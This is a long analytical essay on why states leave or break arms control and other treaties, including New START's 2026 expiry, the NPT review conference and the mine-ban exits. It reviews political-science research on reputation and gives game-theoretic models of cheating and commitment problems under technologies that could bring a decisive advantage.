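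Helfer quotes Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director, who insisted that a country leaving the NPT was not off "the hook of the Security Council". The Council imposed sanctions after North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, but North Korea tested five more times by 2017. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), it has rejected negotiations on its weapons since talks broke down in 2019. North Korea had violated the treaty for years before leaving, which Helfer thought blurred the difference between exit and breach. Although it announced its withdrawal publicly, other states could hardly treat the announcement as evidence of good faith.

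### Leaving because another party broke the treaty

The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 in response to a Russian violation. When a government leaves for that reason, other states have less reason to doubt its promises, since it has shown only that it will not observe limits that the other side breaks. But they have to judge whether the violation caused the exit or gave the government an excuse to leave a treaty it already wanted to leave.

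The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 allowed its members to fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The United States accused Russia of restricting flights over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, and near its border with Georgia. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in May 2020 and left on 22 November. Many European allies agreed that Russia was violating the treaty but wanted to stay in it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Trump administration also questioned whether the treaty served American security. The United States had excellent satellites and needed the flights less than its allies did, so the violation was probably not its only motive.

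Russia announced in January 2021 that it would follow the United States out of the Open Skies Treaty. It complained that the remaining NATO members would not promise in writing to withhold their surveillance images from Washington. The Biden administration decided that May not to rejoin, and Russia left in December. The United States had left in response to partial Russian non-compliance, but the two withdrawals ended all treaty flights over both countries. The other members kept the treaty among themselves.

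The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks, artillery and combat aircraft, shows how hard it can be to decide which side broke its commitments first. Russia suspended its participation in December 2007, partly because NATO members had not ratified an updated version from 1999. They had refused because Russian troops remained in Georgia and Moldova despite Russia's promises to remove them. The treaty allowed withdrawal but not suspension, so Western governments considered Russia in violation. Russia formally left on 7 November 2023, blaming NATO's enlargement, but this changed little in practice because it had already ignored the treaty for nearly sixteen years.

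Five days earlier, Putin had signed a law cancelling Russia's ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. Russia remained a signatory and the treaty had never entered into force, so this was not a withdrawal. The US Senate had rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia had ratified it in 2000. Putin said he was matching the American position, and Russian officials promised not to test unless the United States did. Russia was objecting to an unequal commitment, since the United States had never fully accepted the treaty's obligations and so could not have breached them.

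### How did New START end?

New START limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and both completed the required reductions by 2018. When Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, he cited Western efforts to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia in Ukraine, and British and French nuclear weapons. Neither complaint was about an American breach of the treaty. The State Department called the suspension "legally invalid".

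Both sides then shared less information with each other. Isachenkov (2023), in *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*, reported for the Associated Press that a senior Russian diplomat had announced that Russia would stop even giving notice of missile tests. But Russian officials have since said they remain committed to notifying the United States of ballistic missile launches, as a separate 1988 agreement requires.

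In September 2025, with New START about to expire, Putin offered to keep its numerical limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump at first said this sounded like a good idea. In January, however, he told The New York Times, "If it expires, it expires. We'll just do a better agreement," according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump on New START* (2026). On 4 February, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that real arms control was impossible without China (Kimball, *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*, 2026).

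New START expired the next day. The Cyprus Mail's *Trump rejects Putin offer of one-year extension of New START deployment limits* (2026) reported a post in which Trump called for "a new, improved and modernized Treaty" instead of an extension. Two days later, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while talks continued. That would have been a weak substitute, since outsiders can't judge whether either side is keeping to unpublished terms. On 11 February, Russian officials said they would keep the old limits as long as the United States did.

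DiNanno told the Senate in March that the treaty was always going to expire, because the Biden administration had used its only extension in 2021. This was true but did not address Putin's offer of voluntary restraint, which needed no extension. DiNanno also said he would have opposed extending the treaty because it left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China's whole arsenal. He argued that China had used the period of American and Russian restraint to expand. China's expansion is a serious reason to want different limits, but it is less clear that the treaty caused it, since China would have been free to build with or without one.

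In July, Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, said that the treaty had lapsed because Washington wanted to use its spare nuclear capacity, according to the state-owned outlet Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026). Both countries have spare capacity, because they keep reserve warheads that they could load onto existing missiles. Russia can say that it offered to continue the limits, but it had blocked inspections and data exchanges for years, which made its compliance harder to check.

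The United States has since proposed multilateral talks on nuclear risks, transparency and testing. In April, a Chinese official said that Beijing had "no interest" because it saw the proposal as a way for Washington to shift responsibility for disarmament onto others. Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said after the NPT conference in May that the conditions for serious talks were missing. By May, the five recognised nuclear powers had not agreed on American proposals that they announce missile launches and improve their crisis communications. On 6 July, China tested a submarine-launched missile, reportedly after giving the United States little notice.

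The November summit in Shenzhen produced a promise of dialogue but no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Trump said that morning that China had asked whether the United States would cut 2,000 weapons if China halted its build-up. He called this "a hard thing" for him to do. Xi Jinping's published statement did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first, which may be a small opening or only an omission. The next day, Ryabkov saw no grounds to expect formal arms control talks with Washington, with or without China, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

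The Arms Control Association pointed out that the three countries have already been in a formal dialogue on nuclear matters with Britain and France since 2010, but it has produced no tangible results on arms control.

### Members of the NPT disagree about Iran and disarmament

These disputes also affected the NPT review conference, which some 130 states attended from 28 April to 22 May 2026. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, withheld the final document because members could not agree on how to treat Iran's nuclear programme and the US-Israeli war on Iran. This was the third review conference in a row to end without agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026).

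A failed conference does not end the NPT or release any member from it. But the nuclear powers have promised under the treaty to negotiate towards disarmament in good faith, and non-nuclear members accept their own restrictions partly in return. DiNanno said in March that nobody could accuse the United States of failing to try. At the conference, China and Russia expressed regret that Washington had passed up chances to negotiate a successor to New START, and urged it to consider the one-year offer. Viet warned that the "growing attractiveness" of nuclear weapons was putting pressure on established norms.

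### Leaving because of a state outside the treaty

In 2025, several of Russia's neighbours began leaving treaties that Russia had never joined. Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions on 6 March, the first country to do so. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in June that they would leave the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines, followed by Finland in July and Poland in August. All five exits from the mine convention had taken effect by late February 2026. The governments said they might need mines to defend themselves against Russia, which has used both mines and cluster munitions in Ukraine.

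A state leaving the mine convention must explain its reasons in full, but other members cannot reject them. If the state is at war, its withdrawal does not take effect until the fighting ends. Ukraine therefore announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the convention, and several members objected that the convention does not allow suspension.

These five countries left the mine ban because a threat had grown since they joined, the kind of reason Helfer thought would least harm a state's reputation. None of them accused another member of breaking the ban, and Russia had little basis to complain that they had broken a promise to it. But the ban was meant to protect civilians in wartime, when armies most want mines. If members leave as soon as they expect to fight, the ban will mainly restrain states that do not need mines.

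### A promise broken without any exit

Ukraine had earlier relied on a promise that no government ever formally withdrew. When the Soviet Union collapsed, it left about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads in Ukraine, though Moscow kept the means to launch them. In the Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders and not to use force against it. Ukraine joined the NPT as a non-nuclear state and had sent the last warheads to Russia by June 1996.

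Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Its officials have argued that the Budapest Memorandum only ruled out using nuclear weapons against Ukraine, but the text separately forbids the use of force and requires respect for Ukraine's borders. Russia had also accepted similar duties under the UN Charter.

In the Budapest Memorandum, American negotiators chose the word "assurances" over "guarantees" because the United States did not want to promise to defend Ukraine. The parties agreed to consult if questions arose about the memorandum's commitments, and to seek action from the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, if Ukraine faced nuclear aggression.

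The bargain also had the weakness that Helfer described in treaties where one side carries out its part first. Ukraine finished its part within two years, but Russia had to keep its promise indefinitely, and Ukraine could not take the warheads back when Russia invaded. Some scholars doubt that Ukraine could have turned them into a usable deterrent, since it did not control their launch codes and would have faced heavy pressure to give them up.

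## Do governments judge one another by their records?

Russia openly broke its written promise to Ukraine, and every government that now negotiates with Moscow knows it. It is harder to find out whether this knowledge changes what governments expect or do. Political scientists have studied the question using diplomatic archives, data on wars and alliances, and surveys. Many studied reputations for resolve, meaning a willingness to risk war, and their results may not hold for promises to limit weapons.

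### What do leaders look at in a crisis?

The American political scientist Daryl Press doubts that past conduct matters much. He compared two explanations of how leaders decide whether to believe an adversary's threat. They might look at whether it carried out its earlier threats, or at whether it has the power to carry out this one and enough at stake to want to.

Press's doctoral thesis, *What causes credibility?* (2001), uses American and British archives to study the crises over Berlin and Cuba between 1958 and 1962. The Soviet Union repeatedly made threats in those years and then backed down, so leaders who judged by past conduct should have taken each new threat less seriously. Press found that American and British officials instead came to see Soviet threats as more credible, as he expected from the balance of power and interests. The same officials worried constantly about their own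 countries' reputations.

In *The Credibility of Power* (2004), Press reported a similar pattern in Nazi Germany. German leaders believed British and French threats while the military balance favoured the Allies, and dismissed them once it shifted towards Germany. He brought this work together in his book *Calculating Credibility* (2005).

He studied only a few crises, and in all of them leaders were judging threats. A leader facing a threat can usually get some idea of the other side's army. It may be much harder to see whether a rival is keeping a ban on a weapon, so a government may have more reason to consult the rival's record. But governments can also judge a treaty partner by its present interests. The Federation of American Scientists used this approach when it argued that Russia had good reason to keep New START.

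Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo argued in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) that sceptics like Press had looked for reputation in the wrong place, because a state's past conduct affects what others think its interests are. If a country gives up one distant colony without a fight, its rivals may conclude that it doesn't care much about distant colonies. In a later crisis, their officials may say that the country has little at stake without mentioning the colony it gave up.

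Their example is Argentina's 1982 invasion of the Falkland Islands, a British territory. Argentina's foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, had concluded from British behaviour since the Suez crisis of 1956, and most recently in Rhodesia, that Britain would make a deal rather than fight. Argentine officials discussed these precedents before the invasion. During the crisis they said only that Britain did not value the islands enough, so a historian who read only the papers from those weeks would find no direct sign that Britain's past had mattered. The precedents misled them, since Britain sent a fleet and retook the islands.

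Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also examined a database of 2,332 military disputes between 1816 and 2001. They counted a country as having backed down if it yielded without using force, and assumed that the effect on its reputation would fade over ten years. They allowed for military strength, distance, alliances and how often the country got into disputes. A country that had backed down the year before was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not backed down for ten years. The chance of a challenge from countries that had taken no part in the original dispute rose by less, about 60 percent. It made no clear difference whether the leader who had backed down was still in office.

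A country that had just yielded over territory was more than fifteen times as likely to face another territorial challenge, while yielding over something else had a much smaller and less certain effect. This fits Downs and Jones's view that states judge one another separately in each field.

The main result held when Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo compared each pair of countries only with itself over time. This removes the effect of lasting differences between pairs. But a country may back down because it has recently become weaker in a way the data don't show, and its rivals may be reacting to that weakness rather than to its backing down. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo left open whether states acquire similar reputations for honesty and reliability.

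Rivals may even judge a leader's resolve by the leader's behavior at home. *Domestic Sources of International Reputation* cites an aide to the Speaker of the House who had met Soviet officials in Moscow and said they were impressed by President Ronald Reagan's handling of a domestic dispute.

### Can an enemy earn a good name?

Mercer (1996), in *Reputation and International Politics*, used social psychology to explain why some reputations form and others do not. He argued that people tend to attribute conduct they dislike to the other side's character, and conduct they like to its circumstances. A reputation forms only when people attribute conduct to character, because circumstances change. When an enemy stands firm, a government decides that the enemy is stubborn or aggressive and will stand firm again. When the enemy backs down, the government decides that the enemy had no choice on that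 occasion.

Mercer studied a series of crises before the First World War and, later, the Korean War. In a summary of his work quoted in *America's Reputation Isn't On The Line* (Appel, 2013), he wrote that leaders did worry about their reputations but were often mistaken. When North Korea attacked the South in 1950, US Secretary of State Dean Acheson was certain that American credibility was at stake. By Mercer's account, the French were more afraid that the United States would start a larger war than that it would do nothing.

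If governments judged treaty compliance in the same way, enemies could not build trust by keeping their agreements. A government would be pleased when its enemy complied, so it would attribute the compliance to inspectors, lack of money or fear of retaliation. When the enemy cheated, the government would blame the enemy's character and expect more cheating.

In the example of the faithful and opportunist states, passing two tests raised the rival's estimate of the chance that the state was faithful from 50 to about 80 percent. A rival that attributes every pass to circumstances stays at 50 percent however many tests the state passes, but a single breach in a hard test still lowers its estimate to about 2 percent.

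Some of this caution is reasonable, because a state under close inspection may have had no choice but to comply. It becomes a bias when a government uses circumstances to explain a rival's good conduct but not its bad conduct. *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* quotes an example from Mercer's book. When a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner in 1983, Reagan blamed the nature of Soviet society. When an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, he blamed the situation. The cases differed, since the American ship was fighting Iranian boats at the time, but Reagan's explanations also fitted what he already believed about each country's armed forces.

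Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's results count against the strictest form of Mercer's theory. By his reasoning, a government should learn nothing when an opponent backs down, because it welcomes that outcome, yet countries that backed down did face more challenges. Governments may be less willing to learn from an enemy's compliance, since believing that an enemy is honest encourages them to lower their guard, while believing that it is weak encourages them to demand more.

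### Do states look at promises when choosing allies?

The clearest evidence about promise-keeping between states comes from alliances. In *The Costs of Reneging*, Gibler (2008) studied occasions when leaders could uphold an earlier alliance commitment, and what happened to those leaders afterwards. He compared pairs of states and tracked each leader's record throughout their time in office. He found that the record affected both the formation of new alliances and behaviour in disputes.

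Crescenzi, Kathman and colleagues found in *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation* (2012) that, from 1816 to 2000, states with a record of keeping their alliance commitments were more likely to gain new allies. In their theory, a government pays most attention to how a possible partner has treated states similar to its own.

States that keep their alliances may also be attractive partners for other reasons, such as having a stronger army. *Previous commitments & future promises* criticises Gibler's theory for neglecting states that break an alliance because they lack the military resources or the support at home to keep it. Other governments might avoid such a state even if they thought its leader was honest.

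Governments seem to make some allowance for circumstances. In *How International Reputation Matters*, LeVeck and Narang found that governments were more likely to form new alliances with states that had broken alliance commitments in hard times, when many others were doing the same, than with states that had broken them in easier times. This fits Guzman's point that other states learn little from a breach they expected.

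The same researchers found in *International Reputation and Alliance Portfolios* that states tend to put unreliable partners into alliances with several members, and to form more alliances overall, so that one failure does less harm. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, writing in War on the Rocks, cited research showing that states that keep their commitments get better terms from their allies. So a poor record can change the terms of an agreement without preventing it. But two nuclear rivals cannot spread the risk across several partners.

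Ordinary people also react to an ally's record. In a University of Georgia dissertation, Leppo surveyed South Koreans about partners of varying reliability. Respondents trusted the agreement less and wanted less military integration when the partner was unreliable.

### Why do lenders care about the record?

Michael Tomz found that investors judge governments by whether they have repaid their debts. His book *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007) covers three centuries of lending to foreign governments. Courts can rarely force a government to repay, so investors have to guess whether it will. Tomz argued that investors sort governments into those that pay even in bad times, those that pay only in good times, and those that may default at any time. New borrowers paid higher interest because they had no record, and their rates fell as they kept repaying.

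Investors changed their minds about a government mainly when it surprised them, by paying in hard times or defaulting in good ones. Argentina's government, for example, kept paying its foreign bondholders during the Depression of the 1930s, when most of Latin America defaulted.

Lenders are in a much easier position than arms negotiators. They know at once when a government misses a payment, they can charge a doubtful borrower slightly more, and they can lend a little to many governments. A state that wrongly trusts a rival to destroy the rival's weapons could lose far more than money, and may not discover the cheating for years.

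### Who reacts when a state leaves a treaty?

Governments also respond when a state openly withdraws from a treaty, but mostly if they belong to that treaty themselves. Schmidt studied 222 occasions between 1945 and 2010 when a state was the first to leave a multilateral treaty on its own. He tested whether other states then became less willing to join treaties that the departing state already belonged to.

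He compared the treaty's remaining members with non-members that had been similar over the previous four years, including in their trade and cooperation with the departing state. His method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change among non-members from the change among members:

effect of withdrawal = change among members − change among non-members

In the seven years after a state withdrew from a treaty, the remaining members joined 7.9 percent fewer treaties with that state than they otherwise would have. For a treaty of average size, this would mean 339 ratifications instead of 368. Non-members did not noticeably change their behaviour. If a war or recession reduced both groups' cooperation with the departing state equally, subtracting the change among non-members from the change among members would remove its effect.

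This is hard to explain with the standard theory of reputation. Any government can learn about a withdrawal, so if withdrawing showed that a state was unreliable, non-members should have become more cautious too. Schmidt concluded that governments learn mainly from their own dealings with a state. When France left the agreement on NATO forces in 1966, President Lyndon Johnson told American officials not to retaliate, but senior American and West German officials still sought extra concessions to punish France. Meanwhile, the Soviet ambassador in Paris said Moscow would be happy to sign an alliance or non-aggression treaty with France.

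Schmidt also found that withdrawals drew a stronger reaction when they attracted more public attention. Leaving a security or economic treaty reduced cooperation in other fields more than leaving a human rights or environmental treaty did.

Only nine of the 222 withdrawals were from security treaties, and Schmidt left out states that stopped complying without formally leaving. His measure of cooperation is indirect, since a government may ratify a fishing convention without thinking much about whether a particular member is reliable. The remaining members may also cooperate less with the departing state out of anger, even if they still expect it to keep its other promises.

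### How far do people think a breach spreads?

Kim (2019), in *Reputation and Compliance with International Human Rights Law*, tested this with surveys of 1,098 Americans and 1,000 South Koreans in late 2016. Everyone read about an imaginary treaty in which South Korea had promised the United States not to mistreat prisoners of war. Some were told that South Korea had kept the promise, and others that it had broken it by mistreating captured North Korean agents. In the scenario, the two countries were now considering a new treaty to protect historical monuments in wartime.

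Kim asked the Americans how likely South Korea was to keep the new treaty, and asked the South Koreans what they thought Americans would believe. Reading about a breach instead of compliance lowered the Americans' answers by 23.3 percentage points and the South Koreans' guesses by 12.6 points.

Kim then looked only at people who had read about the breach, and varied the subject of the new treaty. Americans were 4.7 points more confident that South Korea would keep a treaty on monuments than another treaty on prisoners, and 10 points more confident about a treaty on tariffs than one on monuments. South Koreans also expected Americans to be more forgiving about monuments than about prisoners, but their expectations for monuments and tariffs did not clearly differ. Kim concluded that people may overestimate how widely a breach will damage their own country's reputation, and may demand compliance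 partly because of this mistake.

The breach may still have lowered the Americans' trust in South Korea on tariffs. If they would have trusted a compliant South Korea equally on monuments and tariffs, the drop was about 13 points. The experiment cannot confirm this figure, because Kim did not ask anyone about a tariff treaty after describing South Korea as compliant. Americans also knew South Korea as an ally, and might have been less willing to judge the two subjects separately if the violator had been Russia or China.

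### Can a breach mark a state as a threat?

In *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, the American lawyer Andrew Blandford argued that a breach can make a state look dangerous as well as unreliable. Governments know little about one another's intentions, but they can all see the limits a treaty sets. When a state violates those limits, others may conclude that it will not respect limits it has accepted. The breach also helps them act together by giving them what game theorists call a focal point, here an obvious basis for agreeing that the state is a threat. They may then form an alliance against the violator, build more weapons, or stop cooperating informally, for example by refusing to let it use their bases.

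One of Blandford's main examples is the start of the Cold War. Harry Truman became president in 1945 with limited information about Soviet policy, and soon complained that the Russians did not keep their agreements. George Elsey, a White House aide, thought Truman gave too much weight to this "rather narrow point". In 1947, Truman said that the Soviet Union had not kept a single agreement and that he had to use "other methods".

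Truman clearly judged the Soviet Union by its record. But many of the promises it broke concerned Eastern Europe, where it was bringing governments under its control, and this would have alarmed Washington even without any agreement. Blandford accepts that weapons and the use of force are threatening in themselves and argues that a breach adds to the alarm, but it is hard to tell from a case like this how much.

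Blandford also acknowledges that his theory might have predicted a stronger reaction to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which many commentators considered illegal. Turkey and Saudi Arabia denied the United States bases or transport rights, but no formal alliance formed against it. He attributes this limited reaction partly to American power and distance. That explanation is largely compatible with Press's view that governments look mainly at power and interests.

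### What do rivals do when they negotiate over weapons?

Reputation has become harder to dismiss since Press and Mercer wrote. In *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2021), Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler described recent books as an important step towards consensus that reputation matters, and discussed when it matters most. The evidence that a reputation for keeping promises matters is best where governments choose allies or investors choose borrowers.

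None of these studies directly tests how rivals decide whether to limit weapons. Gibler studied the choice of allies, as did Crescenzi and colleagues, and Kim's respondents judged an ally. Schmidt's data exclude the two-party treaties through which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their arsenals. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo studied adversaries, but they measured who backed down in disputes. Historical cases come closer, but the effect of a rival's record is difficult to separate from everything else its leaders were doing.

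In 1985, just before Reagan's first meeting with Mikhail Gorbachev, American officials disagreed about the Soviet record of keeping treaties. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and his assistant Richard Perle claimed that Soviet violations threatened vital American interests and made negotiation useless. Secretary of State George Shultz and the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the Soviet Union was largely complying. Both groups cared about the record, but it did not settle whether to negotiate. Reagan promised to keep observing the existing agreements.

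Blandford credits arms control and verification with helping Reagan and Gorbachev believe each other's commitments. Yet Reagan signed the INF Treaty in December 1987 while his government still considered the Krasnoyarsk radar a violation, so the Soviet Union did not need a clean record to get the treaty. Gorbachev's offer to destroy more missiles than the United States would, and to let American inspectors watch, probably did more to persuade Reagan than Soviet conduct under earlier treaties.

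## Why does suspicion rise when a technology may bring decisive advantage?

Reagan could sign the INF Treaty with a government he still accused of cheating partly because the United States could withstand some undetected cheating. If Moscow had hidden a few dozen missiles, both countries would still have had thousands of other nuclear weapons. Trusting a rival is much riskier when the treaty covers a technology that may bring a decisive advantage, meaning a lead so large that others can no longer resist its holder, punish it or catch up.

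When a technology may bring decisive advantage, a state becomes harder to trust even if its record has not changed. It has more to gain by cheating, its partner has more to lose by trusting it, and its past conduct is weaker evidence because it had less to gain by cheating before.

### When does cheating pay?

Temptation is what a state would gain by breaking an agreement while the others keep it. In the tariff model of Downs and colleagues, a threat to end the treaty for good deterred any country that stood to gain less than 19 times the treaty's benefit per period. But that model assumes that the victim can still carry out the threat. If the cheater might win outright, complying pays only as long as:

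g ≤ (1 − w) × [δ ÷ (1 − δ)] × (c − p)

Here g is the one-time gain from cheating, c is the value of a year of cooperation, and p is the value of a year after cooperation has collapsed. As in the tariff model, δ is the discount factor, the weight on next year's benefits, and δ ÷ (1 − δ) is the total weight on all future years. The chance that the cheater escapes punishment by winning is w.

Suppose, for illustration, that δ is 0.9 and that cooperation is worth 1 a year more than its collapse. A state that is certain to be punished will cheat only if it would gain more than 9. With a 50 percent chance of escaping punishment, it will cheat for any gain above 4.5. With a 90 percent chance, it will cheat for any gain above 0.9, which is less than one year's benefit from the agreement.

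The formula probably understates the problem, because it assumes that a winner does no better afterwards than it did under the agreement. A state with a decisive advantage could dictate terms to everyone else. If winning is worth 1 a year more than cooperation, and the cheater has an even chance of winning, the expected reward cancels the expected punishment. The limit is then zero, so any immediate gain makes cheating worthwhile.

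Scholars of cooperation often want states to care more about their future dealings, and *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) discussed ways to lengthen this "shadow of the future". Caring more about the future helps cooperation when the victim of cheating can retaliate later. When cheating could end the contest, it may instead make cheating more attractive, because a state that cares more about the future also puts more weight on the years of dominance it might win.

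Fearon explained this in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) with the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. With no sheriff to protect them, neither can believe the other's promise to leave him alone. Repeated dealings don't help, because a man who has been killed cannot punish the other for breaking his promise.

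In 1939, Germany treated the same promise differently depending on whether the other side could hit back, much as the formula predicts. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) recounts that Britain, France and Germany all accepted President Franklin Roosevelt's appeal not to bomb civilians. Germany then heavily bombed Poland, which had little means of retaliating and made only one air attack on German soil. But Britain had a large bomber force, and Hitler at first ordered his commanders not to provoke an air war with it.

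The political scientist James Morrow found a similar pattern in 48 wars between 1900 and 1991. When one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always did too, according to *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023). Morrow concluded that states rarely restrain themselves unless their opponents do too.

### How sure must a state be?

A government with no wish to cheat may still refuse to hold back because it fears being the only one that does. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrated this with Rousseau's stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post. They would all rather eat stag than rabbit, but if one runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. A hunter who doubts his companions may therefore chase a rabbit himself.

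Let R be the value of mutual restraint, T the value of cheating alone, P the value when both cheat, and −L the result of holding back while the other cheats. If q is the probability that the other side complies, restraint is worth qR − (1 − q)L on average, and cheating is worth qT + (1 − q)P. Restraint is the better choice if:

q ≥ (P + L) ÷ (R − T + P + L)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, which is how likely the other side must be to comply for restraint to be worthwhile. If R = 4, T = 3 and P = 1, the state prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome. With that preference unchanged, the threshold is 67 percent when L is 1, 91 percent when L is 9, and 99 percent when L is 99.

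The earlier example of faithful and opportunist states illustrates how much a record could help. With no record to go on, the rival put the chance that the state would pass a hard test at 75 percent. Two passed tests raised that estimate to 89 percent, and a third would raise it to 93 percent.

| Loss from holding back while the other cheats (L) | Confidence threshold | Record needed in the example |
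|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | None |
| 9 | 91% | Three hard tests passed |
| 99 | 99% | No record is long enough |

In the last row, even a rival known to be faithful would fall just below the exact threshold of 99.01 percent, because a faithful state complies 99 percent of the time. The rival's record affects the decision only in the middle row. A government can take the risk without a record when little is at stake, but even a good record may not be enough if its survival depends on the rival's compliance.

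If a state gains more by cheating while its rival complies than it does from mutual restraint, even complete confidence in the rival's compliance does not make restraint worthwhile in a single encounter. Only the fear of later punishment can make it worthwhile.

Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited was the main force behind the security dilemma, in which a state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe. A hunter who will starve tonight without food may leave a group stag hunt to chase a rabbit, even if he loves venison and trusts his friends. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria had strong neighbours on every side and could not wait, so it tried to stop disturbances early, even by interfering in smaller states.

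A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does before it chooses. If a breach could be fatal, it has to decide in advance, and its precautions may look like preparations to cheat. American officials debating whether to build the hydrogen bomb disagreed about which position they were in. Jervis recounts that opponents of a crash programme thought the United States could safely let the Soviet Union get ahead for a while, while supporters warned that if the Soviet Union built the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain".

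### Why does a good record lose value?

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled a person who has to decide whether to trust someone with unknown motives. The second person has reason to act reliably for a while, because this is the only way to earn trust, but in some situations later has reason to "cash in" on that trust. Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, applied the idea to politics and noted that an enemy has an incentive to behave like a friend to gain better opportunities later. If the enemy can choose when to exploit the trust it has earned, it will probably wait until the gain is large.

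In the earlier example, twenty years without a violation raised the probability that a state was faithful from 50 to 60 percent, because an opportunist might have broken the treaty in that time. An opportunist that is deliberately building trust would comply as regularly as a faithful state, so a rival would learn nothing from its record, however long.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, examined games with a fixed number of rounds, in which earlier models had left no room for reputation. They found that adding a little uncertainty about what the players wanted made it worthwhile to build a reputation in the early rounds. A good reputation loses value as the last round approaches, because fewer opportunities remain to use it, and a technology that could settle a rivalry would bring that round much closer.

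Few governments could sustain a deception for decades. Leaders die or lose office, and the Soviet Union was already violating the Biological Weapons Convention when it took effect. But a state's record can mislead its rivals even if the state never planned to deceive them. Suppose, as in the first formula, that a state complies whenever cheating would gain it less than 9. It may sincerely keep its treaties for forty years during which cheating would never gain it more than 5, so its rivals learn only that it complies when the gain is that small. If a new technology then raises the gain to 30, the state will cheat, although neither its character nor its goals have changed.

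As Downs and Jones argued, keeping a minor agreement proves little about whether a state will keep a major one. An agreement on a decisive technology could matter more than any the parties had made before, so no earlier agreement would be closely comparable.

### Can two honest rivals trust each other?

Governments may be unable to rely on each other even if neither doubts the other's motives. Fearon described several situations, called commitment problems, in which two states would both prefer some deal to war, but one of them cannot credibly promise to keep it later.

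A declining state may start a preventive war against a rising one before the rising state becomes too strong. In Fearon's account, the declining state may do this because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect the rival to attack. In 1914, German and Austrian leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia could have promised not to use its future strength against Austria-Hungary in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced that promise, and Fearon thought it would not have been worth proposing.

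*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) found that large, rapid shifts of power lie behind all the commitment problems Fearon described. A state that is weak now but will soon be strong has to make concessions to its rival. It can offer a good deal today, but the rival knows that the state will stop honoring it once it no longer has to.

Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1 a year, and a war would destroy a fifth of it. Both value a payoff next year at 0.9 times the same payoff this year (δ = 0.9). Each has a 50 percent chance of winning a war today, but next year one of them will have a 90 percent chance. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.4 a year, or 4 in total. If it waits, it can get at most the whole prize this year and 0.28 a year after that, because its rival could then get 0.72 a year by fighting and will not accept less. That comes to about 3.5,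 so the declining state fights now. If the same shift took twenty years, at two percentage points a year, the rising state could make concessions along the way that left both sides better off than a war.

A technology that might change the balance of power within months would leave little time for such concessions. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to AI far more capable than humans and argues that there is a significant risk of war before any state builds it.

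An advantage from striking first also makes agreements harder to keep. Suppose a war would cost each side 10 percent of what is in dispute. If each side has an even chance of winning no matter who attacks, both will prefer peace under any split between 40–60 and 60–40. If a state wins 55 percent of the time when it strikes first and 45 percent when its rival does, the range shrinks to splits between 45–55 and 55–45. If the figures are 60 and 40 percent, only an equal split remains, and with any larger advantage no peaceful split is stable.

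Fearon doubted that this extreme case had caused many wars. Europe's leaders in 1914 overestimated the benefits of attacking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that summer and didn't reason that one side would always have to attack. Fearon thought it more plausible that the advantages of attacking first make wars with other causes more likely, by leaving fewer deals that both sides would accept.

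### Balloons, bombers and gas

In 1899, governments meeting at The Hague agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons or by similar new methods. The American delegate, William Crozier, proposed the five-year limit. He argued that balloons were then too inaccurate to be useful, but that better aircraft might one day decide a battle and shorten a war.

The participating states kept the ban while it lasted, but they had little reason to break it. By 1907, when a second conference renewed the ban, the Wright brothers had flown and Germany had working airships. France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia did not sign the renewal. An Italian pilot dropped bombs on Ottoman forces in Libya in 1911, and early in the First World War a German airship bombed the Belgian city of Liège, killing nine civilians.

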